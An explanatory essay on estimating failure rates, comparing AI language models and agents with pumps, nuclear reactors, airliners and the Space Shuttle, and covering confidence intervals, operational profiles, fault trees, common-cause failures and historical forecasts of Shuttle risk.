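# Forecasting how often new AI systems fail, compared with established engineering

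## What does it mean to know how often something fails?

Reliability engineers study how often systems fail and why. They estimate how often pumps, aircraft and nuclear reactors fail, and regulators include some of those figures in their requirements. For fly-by-wire controls in airliners, engineers usually read the American rule on catastrophic failures as limiting their probability to one in a billion per flight hour. For the software that protects the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain, the inspectorate accepted one failure per thousand times it is called on to act. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives both figures.

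Developers, users and governments now also want to know how often AI systems fail. They are mostly interested in large language models, which are programs that learn from huge collections of text to write replies to whatever a user types, and in AI agents, which are language models that take actions with tools over many steps. Some estimates rest on thousands of counted trials and have narrow margins of error. Others are personal judgements about catastrophes that have never happened, and informed people differ over them by orders of magnitude. The estimates are this uneven partly because data is scarce and partly because people use the word "risk" for three different questions.

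### Three questions under one word

If a hospital uses a language model to summarise its doctors' letters, the staff may want to know the error rate on repeated tasks, such as the share of summaries that get a dose wrong. They can check a thousand summaries against the letters and count those with a wrong dose.

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, counted safety failures this way. Safety benchmarks usually give a model each test prompt once or a few times, so a model that refuses a dangerous request on the first try but complies one time in fifty will probably pass. Broadwater took about 90 prompts in 18 risk categories from one such benchmark, AIR-BENCH 2024, and repeatedly sampled replies to each at several settings of "temperature", which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Models that scored similarly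 when tested with few replies per prompt could differ substantially in how likely each reply was to fail.

The hospital may also worry about a rare, severe failure, such as an AI agent with access to the records system permanently wiping the records within a year of use. In principle this failure still has a rate, because someone could count how often it happens over many hours of use. But a thousand trial runs will probably include no such failure, and that result fits a true rate of one in ten million only slightly better than one in ten thousand. Statisticians can calculate how many failure-free trials would support a given claim about the rate. Engineers often estimate such rates indirectly with fault trees, diagrams that trace an accident back to the smaller failures that could combine to cause it.

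Some outcomes can happen only once, so there is no series of trials to count and never will be. An example is an AI system causing an accident that kills a million people before 2040. The chance that a stated event happens by a stated date is an outcome probability, and it expresses how strongly the evidence suggests that the event will happen. Risk analysts use Bayesian probability for this, which Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, describes as drawing on all available information, including expert judgement.

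Nobody can check a single outcome probability against what happens unless it was 0% or 100%. If a forecaster gives an event 10% and it happens, the forecast may have been wrong, or it may have been right and an unlikely event occurred. People can check calibration, which is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies over many forecasts. About one in ten of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 10% will happen. Methods for scoring forecasts build on this idea, but they need many resolved questions, and good calibration on next year's elections is only indirect evidence of good calibration on events at the end of the century.

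Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. For example, a hospital that measures its rate of dose errors to within a tenth of a percentage point learns almost nothing from this about its chance of losing the records.

### Fifty failures among ten thousand pumps

A failure rate is the number of failures per unit of exposure, where exposure is the amount of use over which failures are counted. Idaho National Laboratory's *Glossary*, written for reactor data analysts, defines exposure time as the time during which the event could possibly occur. It requires units, because reactor-critical-years differ from calendar hours at a site. If the rate is λ, the expected number of failures in a short time Δt is about λΔt.

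Suppose a water company runs 10,000 pumps for a year and 50 of them fail. The exposure is nearly 10,000 pump-years, so the failure rate is about 50/10,000, or 0.5% a year. For pumps that run round the clock, that is about six failures per ten million pump-hours.

For equipment that is mostly idle, such as a fire pump, running hours matter less than whether it starts when needed. Engineers therefore use the probability of failure per demand, which is the number of failed starts divided by the number of times the equipment was needed. This can't be compared directly with a failure rate per hour. If the reactor's protection system is needed once a year, the Sizewell software's limit of one failure in a thousand demands means one failure in a thousand years. The airliner's limit of one failure in a billion hours means one in about 114,000 years. The Sizewell limit is therefore about 114 times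 looser, although the raw numbers differ by a factor of a million.

The unit of exposure for a language model is less obvious. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, lists the reply, the task, the conversation, the hour and even the token (the fragment of text a model handles at each step) as possible units. A task such as settling a billing dispute may take several exchanges, and whoever is measuring has to decide whether a customer giving up halfway counts as a failure.

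The measured rate of 0.5% could differ from the true rate by chance. If the same year were repeated with the same pumps and the same true rate, there might be 44 failures, or 57. When failures are independent, the typical scatter of a count is about its square root, here seven, and roughly 95% of counts fall within twice that distance of the average, which gives a range of 36 to 64 failures. The exact calculation, which allows for the slight asymmetry in how counts vary, gives 37 to 66, or a 95% confidence interval of about 0.37% to 0.66% a year.

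The 95% is a property of the method. Idaho National Laboratory explains that any one interval either contains the true rate or does not, but if the procedure were applied to many data sets, 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The interval becomes narrower relative to the rate as the number of failures increases. Five failures among 1,000 pumps also give an observed rate of 0.5%, but the interval then runs from about 0.16% to 1.2%.

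The water company can use its failure rate to order next year's spares because it has many nearly identical pumps, everyone agrees on what a failure is, operating conditions stay the same and the records are complete. Without these, the company could still calculate a rate just as easily, but it would be an unreliable guide to how many spares to order.

Suppose that half the pumps are an old model with 45 failures and half are a new model with five. Their failure rates are 0.9% and 0.1%, so the overall rate of 0.5% is wrong for both models. Or suppose that another 30 pumps leaked but kept pumping. If leaks count as failures, the overall rate is 0.8%, well outside the interval, even though only the definition has changed. The AI example also depends on what counts as a failure. Broadwater counted every reply that the automated judge did not label safe and coherent, so the total included gibberish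 as well as harmful instructions. That rule is defensible, but the resulting rate overstates how often replies were harmful.

Conditions matter because the company counted failures in last year's water. If it starts to pump from a sandy river, its 10,000 pump-years of evidence are about a different job. Records matter too, because including trials that do not belong in the count can distort the failure rate as much as leaving out failures. After maintenance, technicians test a pump, and if it does not start, they keep working on it until it does. Idaho National Laboratory warns that a successful test of this sort gives no information about the chance of failure on a later demand. Logging these tests as successful starts makes the pumps look more reliable than they are.

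### Why a design fault has a probability

The bearings in two pumps from the same production line can wear out in different years because of a scratch or a grain of sand that nobody tracks, so it seems natural to treat the timing as chance. Software fails because of design faults rather than wear. These faults are mistakes that its makers built into every copy. Engineers traditionally call wear-out failures "random" and design failures "systematic", which makes it sound as though only random failures need probabilities.

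Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, considers this wording very misleading. A program that has failed on a particular input will fail on it every time until somebody removes the fault, but nobody can predict when such an input will next turn up. Because the failures arrive unpredictably, the same measures, a rate or a probability per demand, suit both cases.

A booking program that crashes for every patient born on 29 February has no randomness in it, but its failure probability depends on which patients it books. In a clinic that sees all ages, about one patient in 1,461 has that birthday, so the failure probability is roughly 0.07% per booking. In a service that books only children born in 2024, it is one in 366, or 0.27%. In a nursery for children born in 2025, the fault never occurs.

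What differs between the three is the operational profile, the mix of inputs and conditions that a system meets in real use. Write P(x) for the share of demand x in that mix, and let F(x) be 1 if the program fails on x and 0 if it does not. The probability of failure per demand is then

p = Σ P(x) · F(x),

with the sum running over all possible demands. In words: add up the shares of all the demands that cause failure. Littlewood and colleagues point out that this is rarely a practical way to predict reliability, since hardly anyone has a full list of failure-causing demands (someone who had the list would presumably fix them). What testers do is draw cases at random from the operational profile, run them and count. If they draw from some other mix, they estimate the failure probability of some other use.

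The formula also shows why the number of bugs is a poor guide to how often a system fails. Littlewood reproduces data that Adams published in 1984 on nine IBM software products. In each product, about a third of the faults would each appear only about once in 5,000 years of running. The most active class, whose faults each had a mean time of 19 months, made up around 1% of the faults or fewer. In Zhao's simplified example, removing a hundred 5,000-year faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 a year, while removing a single fault that appears every five years lowers it by 0.2. For the same reason, a test suite of deliberately hard questions is good for finding faults, but its results are a poor guide to the failure rate in use unless somebody reweights them to match the mix of questions users ask.

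A language model can refuse a prompt on Monday and comply with the same prompt on Tuesday, so F(x) can lie between 0 and 1. Broadwater samples each prompt repeatedly to try to measure it. P(x) is harder to measure. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) sets out a full statistical model of reliability, but its experiments lack real usage data, so they use benchmark data sets as the tasks and weight each by its size. That size reflects how many questions the data set's makers collected, which need not be related to how often a nurse or a tax adviser asks them.

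### Chance and ignorance

Two kinds of uncertainty affect all these numbers, and Paté-Cornell explains them with a die. If the die is fair, we know that each face has a probability of one sixth, but not what the next throw will bring. This is chance variation, or aleatory uncertainty. If the die may be loaded, we don't know the probabilities either, and this is lack of knowledge, or epistemic uncertainty. The distinction is partly a matter of convenience. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, class an uncertainty as epistemic if the person building the model sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and as aleatory otherwise.

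Paté-Cornell adds that statistics address chance variation but generally not lack of knowledge. This seems too strong for a die, since a few thousand throws will show whether it is loaded. But no number of throws will show that somebody is about to swap the die, or that the scorekeeper is recording the results incorrectly. A confidence interval accounts for chance variation in a sample, but it assumes that the sample came from the right population and was recorded correctly.

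A failure rate can be precise but wrong if the check misses some failures. If the hospital uses a second language model to judge 10,000 summaries, and the judge finds 50 wrong doses but misses another 50, the hospital will report a rate of 0.5% when the true rate is 1%. Its interval will be the same as the water company's. A bigger sample makes the problem worse, because with a million summaries the interval shrinks to between 0.49% and 0.51%, and the staff become very sure of a figure that is half the true one.

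Dependence between trials causes a similar problem. Zhao notes that 2,000 observations can hold far less information than 2,000 independent trials. Suppose a model gives 20 replies to each of 100 prompts, and 5% of the replies fail. If we treat the replies as independent, the interval is about 4% to 6%. If the model always does the same thing with the same prompt, there are only 100 independent trials, and the interval is about 2% to 11%. Broadwater acknowledges this problem for repeated sampling, calls independence a practical approximation and warns that the resulting margins may be too optimistic.

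All of this applies outside AI too. In *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) argue that when data on an engineering structure are incomplete or imprecise, its failure probability can only honestly be given as a range or a distribution, not as one precise number. They also observe that engineers still often mix aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in their calculations, even though they understand the distinction well in theory.

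A newly released language model meets only one of the four conditions behind the pump figure: there are many near-identical units, since everyone who uses a given version runs the same trained program. Conditions are not stable, because nobody yet knows what users will ask and the provider can change the service while people are using it. Failure is not clearly defined outside narrow tasks with checkable answers. Records are also incomplete, because there are none from ordinary use on the day of release and many of the later failures will happen in conversations that nobody checks.

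## Where do established engineering fields get their failure rates?

Engineers get most of their failure rates by counting failures of components in service or defects in products leaving a factory. For accidents too rare to count, such as a reactor meltdown, they calculate a probability from the failure rates of the parts. This calculation can be no more reliable than the counts it uses, and it requires further assumptions.

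### Pooled records

Few companies own 10,000 of the same component. An oil platform might have ten valves of one type that each fail about once in 50 years, so its operator would see about one failure every five years. If the operators of 50 such platforms pooled their records, they would see about ten failures a year.

Energy companies have pooled anonymised reliability and maintenance data for over four decades through a collaboration called OREDA. Its databank holds over 41,000 failure records from more than 18,000 equipment units on 292 installations, according to Ocean News' *Accessibility and Efficiency for Oil and Gas Industry Reliability Data*. To pool records, the members need a shared definition of failure. OREDA (2018) separates critical failures, which immediately stop the equipment from working, from degraded failures, which only impair it, and incipient failures, which are imperfections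 with no immediate effect.

American nuclear plants also report to a shared database. Idaho National Laboratory's *System Study* assessed a backup water supply at 69 reactors, using records from 1998 to 2020 of how often the equipment was called on, how long it ran and how often it failed. A longer period contains more failures, which narrows the confidence interval, but the older failures may come from equipment and practices that the plants have since improved. Earlier industry averages typically used data from 1998 onwards, while the 2020 update used only the latest 15 years. The laboratory's *Industry Average Parameter Estimates* attributes the change to continued improvement in performance and to industry comments on the old method. The laboratory gives each result as a distribution of plausible values, which the regulator uses in its risk models of individual plants.

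A single figure from a handbook can also hide the effect of age. Many products fail often when new, because a bad weld or an installation mistake soon causes trouble. The failure rate then falls and stays roughly flat for years, until parts start to wear out and it rises again. Engineers call this shape the bathtub curve. They often describe each phase with a Weibull distribution, in which the failure rate at age t is

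h(t) = (k/c) · (t/c)^(k−1),

where c sets the time scale. The rate falls with age if k is below 1, stays flat if k equals 1 and rises if k is above 1. With k = 2, for example, doubling a pump's age doubles its failure rate.

A failure rate from the flat phase does not show how long a pump will last. The water company's rate of 0.5% a year means that 200 pumps in that phase will have about one failure a year between them. This corresponds to a mean time between failures of 200 years, but no pump will last that long. A manufacturer with two years of records for a new pump may know its early failure rate well but still have to guess from older models when it will wear out.

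### When a defect rate predicts

Factories produce thousands of similar items a day, so they can measure defect rates quickly. Predicting whether this month's rate will hold next month is harder. In 1924 Walter Shewhart, a physicist who worked on telephone equipment at Western Electric, proposed a chart to help with this.

Suppose a factory inspects 400 light switches a day and finds an average of eight defective, or 2%. Even if nothing changes, the daily count will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.02 × 0.98), or 2.8. Shewhart's control chart plots the counts in order and sets limits three standard deviations above and below the average, which makes the upper limit here 16.4. A stable process will produce 17 or more defects on only about one day in 300, so a count that high is a good reason to look for something that has changed.

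Statisticians now call the many small influences that are always present, such as slight differences in temperature, "common causes" of variation. A broken tool or a bad batch of plastic is a "special cause". Staff can find and remove a special cause, but to reduce common-cause variation they have to change the process itself. If they adjust the machine after every day with 11 defects, they are reacting to chance and will probably make the output more variable. Reliability engineers use the term "common-cause failure" differently, for one event that disables several parts together. Such an event would usually be a special cause in Shewhart's sense.

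Suppose two factories each had a 2% defect rate last month, but the first had about 2% every week, while the second had 1% for three weeks and then 5% in the fourth. If they made the same number of switches, the usual formula gives them the same confidence interval, because it ignores the order in which the defects appeared. But next week's rate is likely to be about 2% at the first factory and probably nearer 5% at the second, until somebody finds out what went wrong. The control chart shows the difference, because the second factory's defects rise to about 20 a day in the fourth week.

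Even a long, stable failure record applies only to the process that produced it. If a provider replaces a language model with a new version, the old error rate was measured on a product that customers no longer use. It may still be a reasonable starting guess for the new version, but anyone who uses it that way has to argue that the two versions are similar enough.

### Calculating the probability of an accident

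Reactor meltdowns are too rare, and reactor designs too varied, to estimate a particular plant's meltdown rate by counting past meltdowns. Analysts instead estimate it with probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), in which they trace the chains of events that could lead to an accident and combine their probabilities. Some of the early American plant assessments came soon after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, at Zion in 1981 and Indian Point in 1982, according to a timeline from Idaho National Laboratory.

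The analyst usually begins with an event tree, a diagram that starts from a disturbance and branches at each safety measure, according to whether it works. Suppose a reactor's main cooling pump stops once in 20 years. Two backup pumps should then start, and either one is enough. If neither starts, the operators may still restore cooling by hand, but they fail one time in ten. The core suffers damage only if both backup pumps and the operators fail, so

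damage per year = 1/20 × P(both backup pumps fail) × 1/10.

A real event tree has many more branches, and the analyst adds up the frequencies of all the paths that end in damage.

Analysts calculate the missing probability with a fault tree, which works backwards from a failure to its possible causes and joins them with "gates". One backup pump fails to start if its motor fails, its valve sticks or its circuit breaker stays open, so an OR gate joins these causes. If their probabilities are 0.4%, 0.3% and 0.3%, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.996 × 0.997 × 0.997, or 0.997%. Analysts often add small probabilities instead, which here gives 1%.

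Losing both pumps requires the first and the second to fail, so the analyst multiplies their failure probabilities at an AND gate. If the failures are independent, the result is 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000. With that figure, the event tree gives a core damage frequency of once in two million years.

But the pumps may share a power supply, or the same technician may have reassembled both incorrectly. Suppose a tenth of each pump's failures come from a shared cause that disables both. Each pump then has a 0.9% chance of failing on its own, and there is a 0.1% chance that both fail together:

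P(both fail) = 0.001 + 0.009² = 0.00108,

or about 1 in 900. Core damage is now about 11 times as likely, at once in 185,000 years, although each pump is exactly as reliable as before.

Adding a third identical pump to a pair hardly helps if one cause can disable all three. Suppose each pump has a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and a tenth of that chance comes from a shared cause. The chance of losing all three is then about 1 in 1,000, whereas it would be one in a million if the failures were independent. Keeping two pumps and cutting the shared portion from a tenth to a hundredth lowers the chance of losing both to about 1 in 5,000. Designers therefore put backup equipment in separate rooms, give it separate power supplies or use a different type of machine.

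The shared portion is hard to measure because only a small part of the failure records involves more than one component. Idaho National Laboratory bases its separate estimates for common-cause failures on those records. If five of 50 pump failures had a shared cause, the 95% interval for the shared portion runs from about 3% to 22%. In the example, the chance of losing both pumps could then be anywhere from about 1 in 2,400 to 1 in 450, even if the failure rate of a single pump is known exactly.

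The one-in-ten figure for the operators may be even less reliable. Nuclear analysts routinely estimate such probabilities, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) says in *System Design and Analysis* (2024) that it does not consider it feasible to put numbers on flight-crew errors. A fault tree also includes only the failures that somebody thought of, which is one reason to compare assessments of reactors and the Space Shuttle with what later happened.

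### One in a billion flight hours

Airliner regulators set a numerical target and ask manufacturers for evidence that a design meets it. The usual target, one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, comes from rough arithmetic that British regulators did around the time of Concorde. They put the rate of serious accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed about a tenth of these to faults in the aircraft's systems. New designs were to do no worse, so all system failures together could cause at most one serious accident per ten million hours.

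Nobody could check this total without analysing every system on the aircraft together, so the regulators assumed that systems could cause a catastrophe in 100 ways and divided the total equally among them. That left one in a billion for each. In *System Design and Analysis*, Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities admitted that they had chosen the figure of 100 "arbitrarily".

The limit applies to each such failure condition, for example the loss of all flight controls, not to the whole aeroplane. If a design had 1,000 of these conditions and each only just met the limit, the total would be one catastrophe per million hours, the same as the accident rate regulators started from. The FAA allows less severe failures to happen more often, about once in ten million hours for a failure that could seriously injure or kill a few people, and once in 100,000 hours for one that significantly reduces safety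 margins.

A manufacturer can arrive at a failure rate of one in a billion per flight hour by multiplying much larger probabilities. In one of the FAA's examples, a backup has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of having already failed without anyone noticing. If the system it backs up fails less than once per million flight hours, the chance of losing both is less than one in a billion per flight hour. This is another AND gate, so the multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent.

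The FAA warns that component data are usually too imprecise for accurate estimates, and for catastrophic failures it may accept a calculated figure up to three times the limit. Even an acceptable figure isn't enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, and the FAA treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Its examples of shared causes include leaking fluids, a local fire, a lost power supply and a faulty sensor that feeds several systems.

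### Downer's argument about aviation

Airliners seem to be roughly as reliable as regulators ask them to be. John Downer, who studies science and technology at the University of Bristol, doubts that tests and calculations can explain how anyone knew this in advance. In *Rational Accidents* (2024), he argues that errors can go undetected in even the most rigorous assessments, because tests and models never match the world perfectly.

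*The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) explains that engineers cannot test a system for a billion hours, so they test its parts to a lower standard and multiply the failure probabilities of redundant parts. The tests have to resemble real use in every way that matters, and the engineers may not know what matters. To test a jet engine, for example, they fire freshly killed birds into it, because thawed birds have lost moisture. They still disagree about which birds to use, how many to use and how fast to fire them. Birds also fly in flocks, so a strike on one engine makes a strike on the other more likely, and multiplying the two probabilities understates the risk.

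Small mistakes of this kind hardly matter for a system that is allowed to fail once in 1,000 hours, but when the limit is one failure in a billion hours, a shared cause that the engineers missed can easily be more likely than all the failures they included. Downer points to Fukushima, where the safety assessments were wrong about tsunamis and about whether the backup generators were independent of each other.

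He concludes that confidence in a new airliner comes from the service record of earlier ones. Manufacturers change designs slowly, and they put fly-by-wire controls and composite materials in airliners only after military aircraft had used them for decades. Airlines fly thousands of similar aircraft for many hours, so rare faults eventually appear. Investigators then study each accident, and designers correct what they find. After the de Havilland Comet crashes of the 1950s, designers learned that square-cornered windows concentrated stress in a way that pressure tests had not revealed. The National Academies' *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994) offers independent support, describing how manufacturers study the failures, delays and accidents of previous models when they develop a new one.

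Downer's main counterexample is Concorde, which departed radically from earlier airliners. Only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights with one fatal crash, in 2000. He considers this record at least ten times worse than that of conventional airliners. It is suggestive, but one crash is too little data to estimate the rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about one crash per 9,000 flights to one per two million.

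Some scholars think this kind of doubt matters little to engineers, who can build useful things without perfect tests. Downer quotes the historian Edward Constant's observation that "most of our stuff works most of the time". This is true of phones and bridges, but "most of the time" is far too weak to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours, so Downer seems right to reject the argument.

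A better objection is that airliners may have changed more than Downer's explanation allows. Downer acknowledges that Slayton and Spinardi (2016) found many aviation engineers who regard the move to composite materials as radical. If those engineers are right, the industry can make a large change and keep its safety record, so slow design change can't fully explain that record. Downer replies that engineers who call this change radical must have a very conservative idea of innovation. That reply isn't very convincing without an independent measure of how large a change is, because it is too easy to call a change small because it turned out well.

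The strongest reply is that aviation regulators don't rely on the calculation in the way he suggests. The FAA requires designers to assume that any single part can fail and to make sure the aircraft survives the failure, however small its calculated probability. Fault trees help designers find places where two supposedly separate systems depend on the same thing, so an analysis can make an aircraft much safer even if the probability it produces is wrong by a factor of a hundred. For new systems without good data, the FAA asks for extra safety margins in the design or the analysis, and manufacturers can reduce some of those margins once they have service data.

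This reply explains how a fairly new design can be safe, but not how anyone could know before it flies that its failure rate is one in a billion rather than one in ten million. The FAA itself justifies keeping the old limits by saying that the combination of safe design and analysis has worked in service. So Downer is probably right about where confidence in the number comes from, although he may give analysis too little credit for the safety itself. He does call rigorous analysis and oversight "undoubtedly vital" in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*.

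The Boeing 737 MAX shows that a long service record can mislead too. Boeing based it on an aircraft that had flown since the 1960s, but two MAXs crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019 after new flight-control software responded to a faulty sensor. A fuselage panel then blew out of another MAX in January 2024, apparently because someone had left out its bolts. Downer takes the missing bolts as a sign that Boeing's culture has changed. If he is right, this is Shewhart's problem again, because the old record came from a process that no longer exists.

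### Numbers for hardware, procedures for software

Safety standards outside aviation also set numerical targets. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic and programmable safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels. For equipment that acts only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown system, the average probability of failing when needed must be between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 at the lowest level, and between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 at the highest.

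Engineers calculate whether the hardware meets the target for random failures. They can take failure rates for sensors, control electronics and valves from field data, such as those in *New handbook reliability data for safety equipment* from SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute. For software, the standard instead prescribes development practices, including design methods, reviews and tests, which become more demanding at higher levels. Developers who follow these practices meet the software requirements without having to show that the program fails less than once in 10,000 demands.

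Aviation makes a similar division. The Joint Aviation Authorities explained that nobody can feasibly assess how many software errors remain after development and testing, so manufacturers follow a separate software standard. The FAA bases the required rigour on how severe a malfunction could be. Careful development probably makes software more reliable, but it doesn't produce a failure rate that an analyst could put into a fault tree. Littlewood pointed out that a software failure still has a probability in a given pattern of use, but the standards mostly don't require developers to estimate it.

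A language model falls almost entirely on the software side of this division, so handbooks of component failures are little help in predicting its errors. The usual software development practices don't fit it well either. In those practices, engineers write down what a program should do and then check that each part of the code serves one of those requirements. Training a language model involves automatically adjusting billions of numbers, and developers generally can't say which requirement any one of them serves.

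## How accurate were engineers' forecasts when the technology was new?

Engineers and managers published accident probabilities for the Space Shuttle and nuclear reactors early on. Both technologies later had serious accidents, so we can compare the forecasts with what happened. The Shuttle flew 135 missions between 1981 and 2011. NASA lost Challenger and its crew on the 25th flight, in 1986, and Columbia and its crew on the 113th, in 2003. Most early forecasts were too optimistic. Some were wrong by a factor of about three and others by a factor of thousands.

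### Where the Shuttle estimates came from

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, reported that managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100. At the managers' rate, he pointed out, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) explains how NASA arrived at such a low number. In a 1985 safety analysis, staff at the Johnson Space Center assigned a probability level to each possible failure listed on worksheets. They rated a fracture in the casing or joints of a solid rocket booster, which is close to what destroyed Challenger, as "remote". A separate table equated "remote" with 1 in 100,000. After the accident, NASA's chief engineer told Congress that such figures came from engineering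 judgement because the agency felt it lacked the data, and that 1 in 100,000 was "our design objective". So NASA seems to have used its target as its estimate. Accounts of the official estimate also differ, as a NASA director quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride* remembered it as 1 in 10,000.

Other analysts looked at the record of earlier rockets. The government required a risk study because a Shuttle was going to launch Galileo, a Jupiter probe that carried plutonium. The J. H. Wiggins Company found that other solid-fuel rockets had failed catastrophically between once in 59 and once in 34 launches. The committee overseeing the contract decided that this record was too old to apply and assumed a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for each booster, with 1 in 10,000 as an alternative. In 1983 a second contractor, Teledyne Energy Systems, reanalysed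 the same record for the Air Force. It complained that the first study had disregarded its own data, and it put the boosters' failure rate at around 1 in 100.

*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) lists an estimate of 1 in 35 for the whole vehicle from Robert Weatherwax, who co-wrote the Teledyne study. The most accurate early forecast therefore came from people who assumed that new boosters would fail about as often as old ones.

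NASA had little quantitative analysis of its own because of an earlier forecast that was much too pessimistic. During the Apollo programme, General Electric calculated that the chance of landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely was "less than 5 percent". NASA's administrator thought the number could do irreparable harm and ended the work. Six of the seven crews that set out to land on the Moon did so, and all seven came home. If General Electric's figure had applied to each attempt, the chance of at least six successes in seven would have been about one in ten million.

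Jones argues in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* that fear of failure made Apollo's engineers exceptionally careful, and that dropping risk analysis allowed NASA to later accept a dangerous Shuttle design. The engineers' care could explain some of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, but probably not all of it. The claim about the Shuttle is plausible, but NASA also had strong political reasons to promise a cheap and routine vehicle, and a committee that could override the Wiggins data could presumably have overridden a better analysis too.

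### NASA's estimate in hindsight

Near the end of the programme, Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, estimated what the risk had really been. Hamlin took NASA's then-current probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of the Shuttle and changed the model to match the vehicle as it was at important points in its history, while keeping what NASA had learned about its failures in 30 years of flying. The estimated risk for the first flight was about 1 in 12. That total included a 1 in 600 chance, which Orr (2015) cites, that a flight software error would destroy the vehicle during ascent and the ejection seats would fail to save the crew.

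Hamlin found that the Shuttle's risk fell in steps, rather than smoothly with experience as engineers often expect. It hardly improved over the first 25 flights because NASA hadn't yet dealt with the main dangers. The changes after Challenger cut the total risk by about 40%, which would take a risk of 1 in 10 to about 1 in 17. In the late 1990s, NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the external fuel tank, to follow a government directive. More foam then broke off and hit the vehicle, and the estimated risk rose by about 80%. The repairs and inspections after Columbia reduced it by about 35%.

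These figures come from a model and depend on its version. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) repeats an early press report that put the risk at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights, rather than 1 in 12 for the first. NASA's models also changed in what they included. The National Academies pointed out that the 1995 version left out meteoroids and orbital debris, and that adding the most risk NASA's guideline allowed from them would have raised the total from about 1 in 140 to about 1 in 80. By 2009 this hazard was the largest in the model, at 31% of the total risk.

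Hamlin, Canga and colleagues calculated a risk of 1 in 85 per flight in *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview* and said that this agreed well with the record of two losses in 129 flights, or 1 in 65. This agreement is weak evidence that the estimate was accurate, because the estimate is for the Shuttle after decades of repairs, while the record is an average that includes the much more dangerous early flights. Two losses in 129 flights is also compatible with any constant rate from about 1 in 530 to 1 in 18.

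The hindsight figures may be too high. At 1 in 10 per flight, NASA should have expected two or three losses in the first 25 flights, and it had one. That difference could easily be luck. But Benjamin and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the hindsight estimates, and its probabilities add up to more than six expected losses over the first 120 flights. If the curve were right, the chance of only two losses would be about 5%. Either NASA was fairly lucky, or people who know how two Shuttles were lost give too much weight to the ways others could have been lost.

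John Shannon, the Shuttle programme's manager, said of the true risk that "there was no way to know at the time". Nobody could have known that it was 1 in 12, but an estimate of 1 in 35 existed before Challenger and would have been a much better guide than 1 in 100,000.

### Known risks and missed risks

Benjamin and colleagues asked how much of the early danger a competent analyst could have calculated. They divided this danger into known risks and "unknown or underappreciated" risks, which an analyst either wouldn't think of or would rate far too low. The second group includes dangers that everyone had seen. For example, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) found that debris had damaged the Shuttle on every flight and that foam had come off on most missions, but managers believed that foam couldn't seriously damage the vehicle.

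For the Shuttle, Benjamin adjusted Hamlin's hindsight estimates to what they would have been if neither accident had happened. He replaced the probabilities of a booster failure and of a debris strike with the low values that NASA assigned after it had fixed both problems. This gave the known risk, which is the risk a detailed analysis would have shown. Just before Challenger's last flight, the known risk was about 1 in 50 and the total risk was about 1 in 10, or about five times as high. Before the 87th flight, in 1997, the total was still about three times the known risk.

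This helps explain the managers' mistake. Their figure of 1 in 100,000 was about 10,000 times too low. Missed dangers account for only a factor of five, and the remaining factor of 2,000 comes from risks that a careful analysis could have included.

For rockets without such a model, Benjamin and colleagues used the failure records. The failure rate of Soyuz and Molniya, two closely related Soviet rockets, fell steeply at first and then slowly over more than a thousand launches. Benjamin and colleagues in effect treated the slowly falling rate as known risk and the early excess above it as unknown or underappreciated risk. The table also includes their figures for reactors and other equipment.

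| System | Early risk divided by known risk | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Soyuz and Molniya | about 10 | launch record |
| Space Shuttle, just before Challenger's last flight | about 5 | hindsight model |
| Atlas | about 3 | launch record |
| Delta | about 1 | launch record |
| Nuclear reactors | 4 to 10 | core melts compared with a 1975 forecast |
| Hydro-mechanical devices | about 6 | reliability growth data |
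| US Army equipment | about 3 | reliability growth data |

Delta did best because its makers started from an existing rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Half of Thor's first ten launches had failed, and those failures had already revealed most of the unexpected problems. A ratio of one means that Delta mostly failed in ways its engineers already understood, not that it was safe.

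Only the reactor row compares a real forecast with later events. The other rows divide one hindsight estimate by another, and they depend on judgements about what people could have known. Some early rocket failures probably came from hurried work that engineers knew about, and counting these as unknown makes the rocket ratio too high. If the hindsight estimate of the Shuttle's risk is too high, its ratio of five may be too high as well. I trust the general pattern, that missed risks were often several times larger than known ones, more than any single ratio.

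### How fast do the surprises run out?

The total risk of all four launch vehicles fell at about the same rate. Benjamin and colleagues describe the early part of each record with the curve

p(n) = p₀ · e^(−0.018n),

where n is the flight number and p₀ is the risk at the start. The risk halves when 0.018n equals ln 2, which takes about 39 flights. They think the rates are similar because all four programmes had the same policy of fixing the cause of each failure as soon as it appeared. For the Shuttle, the curve smooths over the steps that Hamlin found, so it would have been a poor guide to how much the risk fell between any two particular flights.

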